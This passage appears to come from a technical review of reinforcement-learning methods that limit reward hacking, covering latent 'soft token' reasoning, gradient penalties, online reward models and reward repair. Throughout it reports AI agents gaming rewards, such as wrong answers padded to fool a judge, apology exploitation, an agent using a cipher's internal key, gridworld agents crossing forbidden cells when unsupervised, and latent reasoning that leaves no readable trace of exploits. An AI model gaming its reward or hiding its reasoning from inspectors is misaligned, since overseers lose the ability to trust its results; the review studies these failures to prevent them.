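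In a supervised warm start, engineers train the model on examples of tool use before they freeze a copy as the reference, so the penalty for departing from the reference keeps the policy close to those examples. Suppose a correct call requires ten particular tokens. If the original model gives each one a probability of 0.3, it writes the call about once in 170,000 attempts, and a policy that always writes the call is 12 nats away from that model. If the warm start raises each probability to 0.95, the model writes the call 60% of the time and the distance falls to 0.5 nats. The penalty can then be strict without preventing the model from using the tool. But if the examples are filtered only for success, they may include careless or destructive calls that happened to work.

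### Soft tokens

Reasoning models usually write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. With soft tokens, the model averages the embeddings of all tokens, weighted by their probabilities, instead of choosing one token at each step. Embeddings are the vectors that represent tokens at the network's input. If the model gives "add" a probability of 70% and "subtract" 30%, the next input is 0.7 times the embedding of "add" plus 0.3 times the embedding of "subtract".

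This process is deterministic, so repeated attempts at a problem produce the same reasoning and reinforcement learning has nothing to compare. Butt, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Tokens, Hard Truths*, therefore add Gaussian noise. If h_t is the average embedding at step t, the network receives

h̃_t = h_t + σ·ε,

where ε is standard normal noise, and the step's log-probability is

ln π(h̃_t | history) = −‖h̃_t − h_t‖² / (2σ²) + constant.

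This is the same kind of Gaussian policy as in the image generators. The noise scale is 0.33 times the root-mean-square size of the token embeddings. A variant called fuzzy tokens uses a temperature near zero, so each average is almost identical to a single token's embedding before noise is added.

The model still writes its final answer in ordinary tokens. It earns 100 points for a correct answer, 10 for a wrong answer in the required format and nothing otherwise. The training loss weights each attempt's log-probability by its advantage over the other attempts at the same problem, and it contains no KL term.

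In the table, pass@32 is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in 32 attempts. The last column shows how poorly the model predicts correct answers to ARC, a set of science questions outside the training domain, so lower is better. In all the mathematics tests, the models reasoned in ordinary tokens, whatever their training method.

| Model and training problems | Training | MATH-500, single best-guess attempt | MATH-500, pass@32 | ARC, negative log-likelihood |
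|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B, MATH | None | 38.0% | 82.0% | 2.86 |
| | Ordinary tokens | 49.1% | 78.7% | 3.19 |
| | Fuzzy tokens | 48.5% | 81.5% | 2.88 |
| | Soft tokens | 44.5% | 82.2% | 2.92 |
| Llama 8B, GSM8K | None | 44.4% | 79.8% | 2.82 |
| | Ordinary tokens | 20.2% | 45.4% | 3.13 |
| | Fuzzy tokens | 44.6% | 83.1% | 2.81 |
| | Soft tokens | 44.7% | 83.9% | 2.82 |
| Qwen 3B, MATH | None | 29.0% | 81.0% | 4.67 |
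| | Ordinary tokens | 59.0% | 83.6% | 5.62 |
| | Fuzzy tokens | 58.1% | 84.4% | 4.74 |
| | Soft tokens | 54.7% | 84.4% | 5.49 |

Training with vectors mostly preserved the original model's behavior, even without a KL penalty. Models trained with fuzzy tokens learned almost as much as those trained on ordinary tokens, yet their ARC likelihoods barely moved, so learning less doesn't explain why they changed less. The soft-token models may have changed less because they learned less, which is consistent with their scores.

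The difference was largest for the 8-billion-parameter model, whose MATH-500 score fell by more than half after training with ordinary tokens on GSM8K, a set of simpler problems. Neither the ordinary-token runs nor the noisy-vector runs used a KL penalty, so the experiment doesn't show that noisy vectors protect skills better than a KL penalty would. ARC accuracy hardly changed under any method, which suggests that the worse likelihoods partly reflect overconfidence.

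The location of the noise mattered more than its amount. In tests with fuzzy tokens on the smaller Llama model, noise at 0.1, 0.33 and 1 times the embedding size gave GSM8K scores of 75.5%, 76.7% and 78.1%. At 3 times, the score fell to 65.4%, below the model's 71.4% before training. Adding the noise to the last hidden layer or to all the output scores also left the model below 71.4%.

### Entropy and KL for vectors

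With fixed noise, a vector with d numbers has an entropy of

H = (d/2) · ln(2πeσ²)

at every step, whatever the network's weights, so an entropy bonus has no gradient. If the number of steps can vary, the bonus becomes a reward or a penalty for length. H is positive when σ is above about 0.24 and negative when it is below, so merely changing the units of the embeddings could switch the incentive from longer reasoning to shorter. Rewarding the entropy of the token probabilities behind each average would have a gradient, but it would encourage the model to blend more tokens into every vector without making its exploration any more random.

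A KL penalty does have a gradient, since with equal noise it is again a squared distance, ‖h − h_ref‖² / (2σ²). Each embedding in the smaller Llama model has 3,072 numbers. If the noise vector is about a third as long as a typical embedding, moving the mean by 1% of an embedding's length gives a KL of 1.4 nats. Replacing one token's embedding with another of the same length at right angles to it gives about 28,000 nats. A penalty coefficient that works for text would therefore almost freeze the vectors.

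The formula measures distance, which is a poor guide to meaning. Words with opposite meanings often have similar embeddings because they appear in similar contexts, so the formula could assign fewer nats to turning "more" into "less" than to replacing a word with a distant synonym. A large shift in one direction may also leave the network's answer unchanged, while a small shift in another changes it.

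The penalty still limits behavior, because the KL divergence between two models' final answers can't exceed the divergence between their joint distributions over vectors and answers. A tight limit on how far the vectors can diverge therefore restrains the answers, but it also blocks many harmless changes.

A frozen copy of the starting model could also serve as a reference policy for soft tokens. Before any training, the smaller Llama model solved 65.2% of GSM8K problems with noisy soft tokens, compared with 71.4% when it always took the most likely ordinary token. The copy would therefore be competent, but it would be hard to vet because people can't read its vectors.

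### Building vectors from sampled tokens

Tang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Multiplex Thinking*, avoid Gaussian noise by sampling K tokens independently at each step and merging their embeddings into one vector. The log-probability of the step is the sum of the K tokens' log-probabilities. If p is the model's next-token distribution, then for the K draws

entropy = K · H(p) and KL = K · KL(p‖p_ref).

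Both quantities have useful gradients and keep their ordinary meaning for tokens. But the experiments set both penalties to zero, so they don't test either one.

On a 7-billion-parameter model, the method averaged 41.6% over six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 37.7% for reinforcement learning on ordinary tokens. But an earlier form of soft thinking reached 40.3% without training, so most of the lead came from using vectors rather than from training on them. The method also kept solving more problems as it was given more attempts. On the 2025 AIME, it solved about 55% of problems at least once in 1,024 attempts, while ordinary reinforcement learning leveled off at about 40%.

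The length limit probably helped, because a method that fits more reasoning into each step has a large advantage when many answers are cut off. When Tang and colleagues limited responses to 4,096 tokens, the original 7-billion-parameter model solved 15.7% of the 2024 AIME problems. The same model scored 55.7% with a limit of 32,768 tokens in *SofT-GRPO* (Zheng, Gu and colleagues, 2026).

### SofT-GRPO and its collapse

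Zheng and colleagues raise two objections to adding Gaussian noise to embeddings. The first is that a vocabulary has far more tokens than an embedding has numbers, so many different token mixtures produce the same vector, and training can't determine which token probabilities to credit. This is a problem for learning but not obviously for safety, because the next step receives only the vector. The second objection, which is more relevant to safety, is that a noisy vector almost never equals a mixture of a few real embeddings, so the network has to process inputs unlike any in its pretraining.

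SofT-GRPO adds the noise to the log-probabilities instead:

g_i = ln p_i + ε_i, y_i = exp(g_i/τ) / Σ exp(g_j/τ), vector = Σ y_i·e_i,

where e_i is the embedding of token i and ε_i comes from a Gumbel distribution. With this noise, the token with the largest g is a random draw from p. The result is always a mixture of known embeddings. Training considers at most the five most probable tokens at each step, so the model can't try a rare token until it has become one of them.

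The temperature τ determines how mixed the vector is. If there are only two candidate tokens and their noisy scores differ by 0.5, the leading token gets 99% of the weight at τ = 0.1 and 88% at τ = 0.25. SofT-GRPO trains at τ = 0.1, so it stays fairly close to ordinary token sampling.

SofT-GRPO scored higher than ordinary GRPO by 0.13 percentage points on single attempts and 2.19 points on pass@32, averaged over three models and five mathematics benchmarks. Zheng and colleagues also report higher scores than Butt and colleagues did, but Butt and colleagues limited their models to 512 reasoning tokens, while SofT-GRPO trained with responses of up to 8,192 tokens.

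Training collapsed when τ was raised to 0.25, and also when another limit on which tokens could enter the mixture was loosened. Both runs moved much further from the reference than the successful run. The method includes a KL penalty, with a coefficient of 0.001, that compares next-token distributions after the same soft inputs. Zheng and colleagues don't report whether a stronger penalty would have helped. The divergence between successive policies stayed below 0.00001 nats during the collapses, so monitoring update sizes would not have revealed the problem.

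They suspect that the model produced vectors outside the space it learned in pretraining. A mixture can't lie outside the region spanned by the embeddings, so their more precise explanation is that the network handles some points inside that region poorly. Staying within mixtures of known embeddings therefore doesn't guarantee familiar inputs.

A different KL term would restrain rare tokens more strongly. The random quantities in SofT-GRPO are the noisy scores g, and for two Gumbel distributions centered on ln p and ln q, summing over tokens gives

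KL = Σ ( ln(p_i/q_i) + q_i/p_i − 1 ).

This formula gives a penalty of 8.2 nats for raising a token's probability from one in a million to 1%, compared with 0.08 for the usual KL between token distributions. The formula would also penalize changes among low-probability tokens that hardly affect the vector.

### A penalty on emitted tokens only

Looped language models run the same layers several times before choosing each token. Williams and Tureci (2026), in *Prioritize the Process, Not Just the Outcome*, train a looped model called Ouro with four passes per token. The model could turn its internal state into a next-token distribution P_t after any pass t, but it samples only from the last one. Their method, RLTT, replaces the usual ln P₄(token) in the training signal with

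Σ ω_t · ln P_t(token),

where the weights ω_t add up to one. This rewards early passes for already favoring the tokens of a successful answer. The KL penalty, again with a coefficient of 0.001, compares only P₄ with the original model's.

The penalty on Ouro covers all of its random choices, because its internal passes are deterministic and only the emitted tokens are sampled. This differs from the similar-looking partial penalty on the robot model, which covered its old outputs but not its new movements. Butt and colleagues use noisy vectors for reasoning, so a penalty on the final answer alone would not keep the reasoning steps close to a reference.

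The penalty no longer covers the output if someone later runs fewer passes to save computation. This is tempting with RLTT because the larger model scored 81.2% on MATH-500 with two passes and 86.0% with four. The two-pass output comes from P₂, and training never penalized P₂ for differing from the original.

RLTT and ordinary GRPO used the same penalty, so comparing them shows the effect of rewarding early passes. RLTT learned to write much shorter answers. On MATH-500, it scored 78.4% to GRPO's 42.4% with a limit of 1,024 tokens, and 89.8% to 80.8% with a limit of 4,096. Its entropy fell faster than GRPO's, yet it gained more from repeated attempts, especially on the hardest benchmarks. A model with low entropy can therefore still produce a useful variety of solutions. The test of repeated attempts compared only the two trained models, so it doesn't show whether either lost variety during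 training.

### Exploring whole lines of reasoning

Changing individual tokens often just rewords the same idea. In *LaDi-RL*, Kang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) try to vary the whole line of reasoning instead. An encoder first compresses written chains of thought into short blocks of vectors, for example 64 per problem. A diffusion model learns to generate such blocks from noise, and the language model learns to write an answer from each block. This supervised stage works like the warm start for tools.

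Reinforcement learning then samples several blocks for each problem and several answers from each block. A block's reward is the average over its answers, so one badly written solution does less to lower the reward for a good idea. The language model learns from the differences between answers from the same block. An added force pushes similar blocks apart while they are forming.

Each denoising step samples from a Gaussian, so a frozen copy of the supervised model could serve as a reference, with squared distance as the penalty. The losses Kang and colleagues give for the blocks and the text use clipping and have no KL term.

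The table gives averages over five programming benchmarks. For the last column, GPT-5 judged what share of the sampled solutions used distinct strategies.

| Method | Single attempt | Pass@128 | Distinct strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 60.6% | 76.4% | 29% |
| GRPO on ordinary tokens | 67.7% | 73.2% | 18% |
| SofT-GRPO | 66.1% | 71.4% | 22% |
| LaVAE-RL, blocks generated in one step | 35.2% | 44.6% | 40% |
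| LaDi-RL | 77.1% | 86.1% | 52% |

SofT-GRPO lost variety here and did worse than the original model at pass@128, although it had improved pass@32 in Zheng and colleagues' own tests. LaVAE-RL produced many different strategies but solved far fewer problems, so variety alone is not enough. Part of LaDi-RL's lead came before reinforcement learning, since its supervised version already averaged 65.6% on single attempts.

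LaDi-RL also collapsed when the block generator and the language model shared weights and only the blocks received a training signal. The average over three benchmarks fell from 65.1% to 46.2%, whereas the same training with separate copies raised it to 70.3%. Kang and colleagues attribute the drop to the lack of a training signal for the shared network's text. This resembles the damage a new robot head can do to its backbone, so a KL penalty on the old text outputs would be a natural alternative to separate copies.

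### Exploitation that leaves no text

Most of the evidence on latent reasoning concerns accuracy, skills and diversity. The rewards come from known answers or program tests, which makes exploitation harder but not impossible. Measuring pass@k at large k also requires an especially reliable checker, because one that wrongly accepts 1% of bad attempts will accept at least one of 128 bad attempts 72% of the time.

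HumanEval+ adds stricter tests to HumanEval, so the gap between a model's two scores shows how many of its programs pass only the weaker tests. Those programs make up about 12% of the original model's HumanEval passes, 10% of GRPO's, 14% of SofT-GRPO's and 8% of LaDi-RL's. These figures give no sign that exploring with latent blocks produced more programs that merely satisfy weak tests. But this is a rough check, because most such programs probably contain ordinary bugs, and a model that had learned to exploit its training tests might not be able to exploit HumanEval's.

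Latent reasoning could also make exploits harder to notice. Ivison and colleagues' terminal agent used the cipher's internal key and described this as cheating in its readable reasoning. A model that reasons in vectors might leave no such description. Printing the most probable token at each step gives a partial transcript, but it can mislead. For example, one vector from a model trained with SofT-GRPO was mainly a mix of "No" and "Yeah", and a transcript would show only one of them.

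Butt and colleagues' results suggest a practical way around this. Their models generally performed best when they trained with vectors and then reasoned in ordinary tokens, so developers could deploy them with readable reasoning and little or no loss of accuracy. Developers could also compare the deployed model's text with the original model's using the ordinary KL divergence. Inspectors could check the readable reasoning, although it might not reflect the model's real reasons.

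## Methods that act on the reward or the gradient

Penalties, anchors and trust regions all restrict how the policy changes. Engineers can instead let the policy change freely and try to keep the reward accurate for whatever it does. This approach suits a new action space because it doesn't require a policy already known to be acceptable, but each method that uses it relies on something else that people have to trust.

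### Penalizing the gradient

Ackermann and colleagues argue that exploits are often sharp peaks of the proxy reward, where a small change in behavior makes the reward drop. For example, a model judge might give full marks to a wrong answer only if it has one particular odd layout. They therefore maximize

J(φ) − (γ/2)·‖∇J(φ)‖²,

where φ is the network's weights, J the average proxy reward, ∇J its gradient and γ the strength of the penalty.

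The gradient is zero at the top of any smooth peak, but noisy updates keep the weights moving around it. At a distance x from the top of a peak with curvature k, the gradient is k·x. At x = 0.1, its square is 0.01 for k = 1 and 100 for k = 100. The penalty on the squared gradient therefore favors flat peaks.

Differentiating the penalty produces a matrix of second derivatives multiplied by the gradient, and this matrix is far too large to compute. A finite difference avoids it. Let g be the gradient of the loss −J at the current weights, and g′ the gradient after moving the weights by a small step ε·g, which makes the loss slightly worse. The product is then approximately (g′ − g)/ε, and the update follows

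g + (γ/ε)·(g′ − g).

Ackermann and colleagues set ε to 0.001 throughout. In their mathematics experiments, γ was also 0.001, so the formula reduces to g′, the gradient at a slightly worse version of the model. They compute both gradients from the same sampled answers, so the method adds little time. In one setup, generating the answers took 7.4 seconds, and the policy update took 0.15 seconds instead of 0.06.

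### From flat peaks to accurate rewards

The theory assumes a Gaussian policy with a fixed spread, so a small change in the weights shifts the average action slightly. If no small change in the weights lowers the reward much, and the weights can shift the average action in every direction, the reward must be nearly constant over actions near the average. This inference also assumes that the slope of the proxy reward changes gradually.

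The theory further assumes that the true reward changes by at most L per unit of distance between actions. Two actions within a distance δ then differ by at most L·δ in true reward. If the proxy scores them more than K apart, and K is larger than L·δ, the proxy must be wrong about that pair. A reward model predicts which action people prefer by applying the logistic function σ to the difference in scores. Its average log loss exceeds that of the true reward by at least

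2 · ( σ(K) − σ(L·δ) )² · P,

where P is the probability that two actions sampled from the policy form such a pair. With K = 2, L·δ = 0.5 and P = 10%, the excess loss is at least 0.013.

The bound shows that sharp peaks imply errors in the reward, but flat regions can contain errors too. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge this and warn that their method could cause reward hacking if a proxy has flat but wrong maxima. They also note that language has no obvious measure of distance between answers, and that changing one digit can make a right answer wrong, so the true reward may not be smooth. Gaussian robot policies fit the theory better, but their outcomes can also change abruptly, since a centimeter can determine whether a cup lands on the shelf or on the floor.

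The penalty may barely change the optimum, as a two-action policy shows. Suppose one weight sets the odds between the useful action from the earlier worked example, with a proxy reward of 0.7, and the exploit, with a proxy reward of 1.0. If the exploit has probability p, then J is 0.7 + 0.3p and its gradient is 0.3·p·(1 − p). The gradient is zero at p = 0 and p = 1, so a policy that always takes the exploit incurs no penalty and scores best at every γ. A large γ can make it harder for training to move from one action to the other, but it would do so even if the higher-scoring action were the good one.

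### Results against a KL penalty

Ackermann and colleagues tested the method on Qwen 2.5 models with three kinds of reward. For general instructions, they trained a reward model on the preferences of GPT-4.1 nano. GPT-4.1 nano also judged the final answers against reference answers. For the GSM8K math problems, either a rule or a small language model checked each answer. The table gives win rates for instructions and accuracy for math.

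| Reward | Parameters | Before training | No regularizer | KL penalty | Gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model, instructions | 0.5 billion | 12.8% | 12.8% | 16.9% | 18.5% |
| | 1.5 billion | 20.6% | 21.7% | 27.6% | 29.2% |
| | 3 billion | 26.3% | 44.2% | 52.8% | 59.2% |
| Rule, mathematics | 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| | 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
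| Model judge, mathematics | 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| | 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

The clearest evidence about exploitation comes from the model judge, which gave high scores to wrong answers padded with brackets and invented HTML tags even though it had the correct solution. Without a regularizer, the larger model's accuracy fell from 37.5% to 1.9%. The smaller model's gradient grew just when the hacking began, which matches the theory. The gradient penalty prevented most of the damage, but the smaller model still finished 15 points below its accuracy with the rule-based reward.

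The rule-based reward gave up to 2 points for a correct answer and up to 3 for formatting, and models trained without the gradient penalty concentrated too much on format. The KL penalty might have done better here with tuning, since its coefficient came from the earlier experiments. (So did the strength of the gradient penalty.)

On a harder mathematics set, the gradient penalty raised accuracy from 46.3% to 57.6%, while training without a regularizer reached 54.8%. Without a regularizer, accuracy on the hardest fifth of the questions fell from 15.2% after 250 steps to 14.3% after 1,000, while accuracy on the easiest fifth rose from 87.0% to 87.9%. Accuracy also fell in the three groups in between, so the pattern looks more like a loss of skill than a form of reward hacking, which is what Ackermann and colleagues call it.

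Two repeats of the whole instruction experiment at 1.5 billion parameters each used a new starting model and reward model. The gradient penalty beat the KL penalty in the original and both repeats. With the most accurate reward model, however, reference resets won slightly more comparisons than the gradient penalty (42.4% versus 40.2%).

The results on Reddit summaries are mixed. With a strong gradient penalty, the reward model became more accurate on the policy's current summaries than at the start of training, which never happened with a KL penalty or with resets. But in an ablation with the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, the best gradient-penalty run won 58.4% of comparisons, while the same model won 62.2% with a tuned KL penalty and more with resets. This is a reason for caution but not a fair comparison, because the ablation used one run per setting and may have differed in other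 ways.

### Flat exploits and new heads

A gradient penalty relies on the reward's errors being sharp, and some are not. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had learned to score answers containing apologies highly. The policy exploited this until training collapsed. An apology can take many forms and appear almost anywhere in an answer, so small changes to the policy would presumably not have lowered the reward much. The driving system that blocks on-ramps is similar, because it can keep the average speed high from many slightly different positions.

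Nobody has shown that the gradient penalty works when engineers freeze the backbone and train only a new output head. Ackermann and colleagues move only the weights of the transformer blocks when they compute g′, not those of the embedding layer or the output head, so their penalty doesn't cover sharpness that comes from the head's own weights. Engineers who train only a head would have to include its weights in the penalty. In the summary ablation, moving all the weights lowered the best win rate from 58.4% to 53.6%.

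*Flat-RLVR* (Kim, Lee and Yoon, 2026) applies a close relative of the method to reasoning models and drops the KL penalty. At regular intervals, it moves the weights a short distance in the direction that most increases the loss and uses the gradient computed there. The distance varies with the stage of training and the difficulty of the prompts. Training this way raised the share of mathematics problems that a model solved at least once in 256 attempts, while accuracy on single attempts stayed about the same. In the paper's theorem, rare correct answers lose probability to common ones more slowly under the method, but the theorem assumes that the helpful term outweighs the error terms, which is nearly the conclusion itself. The experiments are evidence that flatness protects diversity, but they don't test exploitation because the rewards came from known answers.

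### Fresh labels during training

Labeling the policy's current outputs is a more direct way to keep a reward model accurate. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) updated a reward model alongside a 9-billion-parameter language model. For each prompt, the policy wrote 16 answers and a simulated rater compared two of them. The best version also estimated the reward model's uncertainty and used it to choose which answers to compare. With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, it matched a conventional method that used 200,000 comparisons of the original model's answers.

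The method still has a KL term, but only toward a moving average of the policy's own recent weights. In earlier online methods, performance suddenly dropped after enough batches. Asghari and colleagues prevented this by adding a small positive constant to every training signal, so their gains don't come from fresh labels alone. The rater was a reward model built on a much larger language model, and it also decided the final win rates. The experiment therefore assumes that the rater stays reliable however far the policy moves.

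Some methods update the reward model without new human labels. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* feeds it the policy's internal states so it can adapt as the policy changes. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) has the reward model sort the policy's current answers into good and bad, then trains it on the result. This may make the scores more consistent, but if the reward model already scores apologies too highly, training it on its own sorting is unlikely to correct that.

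### Forecasting what an experience would teach

Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, check each surprising experience before the agent learns from it. An experience here is one step: a situation, an action, the observed reward and the next situation. The agent has a reward model, which predicts the reward for each step, and a value function Q, which predicts all later reward. When an observed reward differs from the prediction by more than a threshold, the method works as follows:

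1. Copy the agent twice and train both copies for the same number of steps, one with the new experience and one without it.
2. Run both resulting policies from the same starting situations.
3. Score them with the agent's current reward model and value function, which stay fixed during the comparison.
4. Keep the experience if the copy trained with it scores at least as well. Otherwise, discard it and reset the environment.

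The score for a run of n steps is

Σ γᵗ·R̂(s_t, a_t) + γⁿ·Q(s_n, a_n),

where the sum covers steps 0 to n − 1, R̂ is the reward model and γ is now the discount factor.

In one test, an agent should move a box upward, but a faulty cell gives 5 points of reward whenever the agent presses it, and pressing it repeatedly moves the box down. The copy that trains on this reward learns to press the cell. The current reward model doesn't yet account for the 5 points, so it gives a low score for moving the box the wrong way. When Opryshko and colleagues put the same reward where collecting it didn't interfere with the task, the agent accepted it.

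Comparing the policy before and after a single update didn't reliably stop hacking, because behavior changes only once the value function has begun to favor the exploit, and by then the agent's own scores support it. The gridworld tests instead forecast up to thousands of updates ahead. Rejecting every surprising reward also worked poorly, because it discarded useful information.

If the score is always within e of the true return, accepting an experience can lower the true return by at most 2e compared with ignoring it. With a discount factor of 0.95 and 30 steps, e is at most 15.7 times the largest error in the reward model plus 0.21 times the largest error in the value function. If those errors are 0.01 and 0.5, respectively, the loss is at most about 0.5, on a scale where a reward of 1 at every step gives a return of 20. The guarantee covers one decision at a time, and the reward model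 keeps learning from whatever the agent accepts, so mistakes could add up.

Opryshko and colleagues tested the method on four gridworlds and three simulated bodies, each with a planted flaw in the reward, over 10 random seeds. Agents trained the ordinary way exploited the flaws, while agents trained with the method performed about as well as an "oracle" trained on the true reward.

### When no penalty strength works

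They also asked whether a penalty toward a safe policy could have done the same job. For each gridworld they took the safe policy that the agent had learned before it met the flaw, a hacking policy trained on the faulty reward, and the oracle. A penalty of strength λ on the divergence D from the safe policy ranks the oracle first only if

(J_hack − J_oracle)/(D_hack − D_oracle) < λ < (J_oracle − J_safe)/D_oracle,

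where J is the proxy return and the hacking policy is further from the safe policy than the oracle is. Suppose the safe policy earns 10, the oracle earns 14 at a divergence of 2, and the hacking policy earns 30 at a divergence of 5. Then λ has to be above 5.3 to reject hacking and below 2 to allow the improvement, which is impossible.

The table shows the share of the 10 seeds in which at least one λ worked. Both divergences compare occupancy, as do the penalties Laidlaw and colleagues proposed. The policies either sampled actions from a softmax over their estimated values or chose greedily with 5% random actions.

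| Task | Softmax, √χ² | Softmax, KL | Greedy, √χ² | Greedy, KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box moving | 0% | 0% | 60% | 40% |
| Absent supervisor | 100% | 100% | 40% | 50% |
| Tomato watering | 0% | 0% | 30% | 0% |
| Rocks and diamonds | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

These failures are a problem for reference penalties, because the safe policy was trustworthy and still didn't help enough. But the test ranks only three finished policies. Opryshko and colleagues didn't train any agents with the penalty in this test, and such an agent might have found a fourth policy that was safe and somewhat better than the reference. The table therefore shows that a penalty often can't select the oracle, but a penalty that fails to do so could still allow some improvement.

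### The clean seed data

Instead of a reference policy, people have to trust that the data the agent's reward model first learns from contain no hacking. Without any such data, the method did no better than ordinary training. In the box task, 300 training steps on clean data were enough for every seed.

For the gridworlds, the researchers built a separate version of each environment without the flaw, which requires knowing what the flaw is. For the simulated bodies, they used random movements, which almost never trigger the planted bonuses. Using random movements is encouraging for new action spaces because an untrained head can supply them with no extra effort, but only where exploits are hard to find by chance.

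The seed data may matter more than the forecasts. Opryshko and colleagues tried freezing the reward model after the seed data and letting the agent learn from every experience, with no check. This matched the oracle in five of the seven tasks. In the absent-supervisor task, however, nine of the ten unchecked agents did worse than the worst oracle. The shortest route in that task crosses a forbidden cell, and the observed reward penalizes this only when a supervisor is present. The remaining task, tomato watering, doesn't allow a fair comparison. A bucket makes every tomato look watered, and the check works only because the researchers gave it a simulator that tracks the tomatoes' true state.

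The method also can't reject an exploit that the reward model already scores highly, such as collecting points in the boat-racing game instead of finishing the race. Detection became less reliable when the number of supervisors on the screen changed from one to ten, even though this didn't affect the task. On the simulated bodies, the checks made training 1.8 to 4.2 times slower. Because the checks run after the agent has acted, they can stop it from learning to delete a database but can't prevent the first deletion.

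### Repairing a reward from comparisons

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues start with a flawed reward function that a person has written and learn a correction g, so that the agent trains on

R_proxy(s, a, s′) + g(s, a, s′),

where s′ is the situation that follows action a. In each round, they train a policy on the current reward, record some of its runs and some from a reference policy, and ask which run in each pair is better. They then fit g to all the comparisons so far by minimizing

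The loss adds two terms to L_pref. The first is λ₁ times the average of g² over both runs, in pairs the proxy ranked correctly. The second is λ₂ times the average of g² over the preferred run, in pairs the proxy ranked wrongly.

L_pref is the usual loss for predicting preferences, and g for a run is the discounted sum of its corrections. The other two terms discourage changes to the proxy where it agrees with human preferences. Where it disagrees, they penalize raising the preferred run's score more than lowering the other run's score.

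Suppose the proxy gives 10 points to blocking an on-ramp, 7 to the reference policy's cautious driving and 9 to a smooth merge that nobody has tried. A person prefers cautious driving to blocking. If g lowers blocking to 6, the next policy tries the merge, which now has the highest score. If g instead raises cautious driving to 11, the next policy copies the reference. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues saw this outcome in a gridworld when they used only the ordinary preference loss.

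The correction can also stop too early. If people prefer the merge to cautious driving, the proxy already ranks the two in that order, so g stays the same even if an untried behavior with a proxy score of 8 would have been better than the merge.

This method uses the reference policy for comparison rather than as a target, so the reference can be poor. A randomly initialized reference worked about as well as the original ones, which included imitators of human driving and of pandemic policies. The method is therefore one of the few that suit a new action space where no adequate policy exists. A theorem guarantees that once the policy stops changing between rounds, it is at least as good as the reference, assuming noise-free comparisons that cover all the relevant runs, but this guarantees very little when the reference is random. In three of the four test environments, each round of training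 also normally started from the reference policy's weights, so a competent reference may help in a way that a random one can't.

For the repair to work, the written reward has to contain some information about the task. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues replaced the written reward with a random network, the repair failed to reach near-optimal performance. They recommend learning a reward from scratch in such cases.

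### How much feedback repair needs

Each round compares every recorded run of the trained policy with every recorded run of the reference.

| Environment | Runs from each policy | Comparisons per round | Comparisons in two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gridworld, traffic | 19 | 361 | 722 |
| Glucose control | 39 | 1,521 | 3,042 |
| Pandemic | 79 | 6,241 | 12,482 |

After two rounds, the repaired rewards produced much better policies than any alternative in every environment except traffic, where learning a reward from scratch did equally well. The alternatives included occupancy penalties toward the reference, from which the researchers chose the best using the true reward.

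At one minute per comparison, two rounds of the pandemic task would take a person about 208 hours. But the comparisons in a round involve only 158 runs, so people could probably save much of that time by rating or ranking whole runs. In the experiments, a program instead of a person generated the labels from the true reward, with some random errors. Performance in the gridworld fell when the researchers doubled the noise, which lowers the chance of a correct label from, for example, 90% to 75%.

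The method therefore relies on people who can tell which of two runs is better. Comparing runs is often easier than demonstrating the task, and it is possible even where nobody could demonstrate an action, as with latent vectors. But people have to notice the harm in the recording. They also need somewhere safe to make the recordings, because each round runs a policy trained on a reward that may still be wrong.

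A repaired reward can still fail under further optimization. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained new policies for longer than they had during the repair, results stayed the same or improved in the traffic and pandemic tasks but eventually got worse in the glucose control task. They suggest training a new policy for only as many steps as the repair used.
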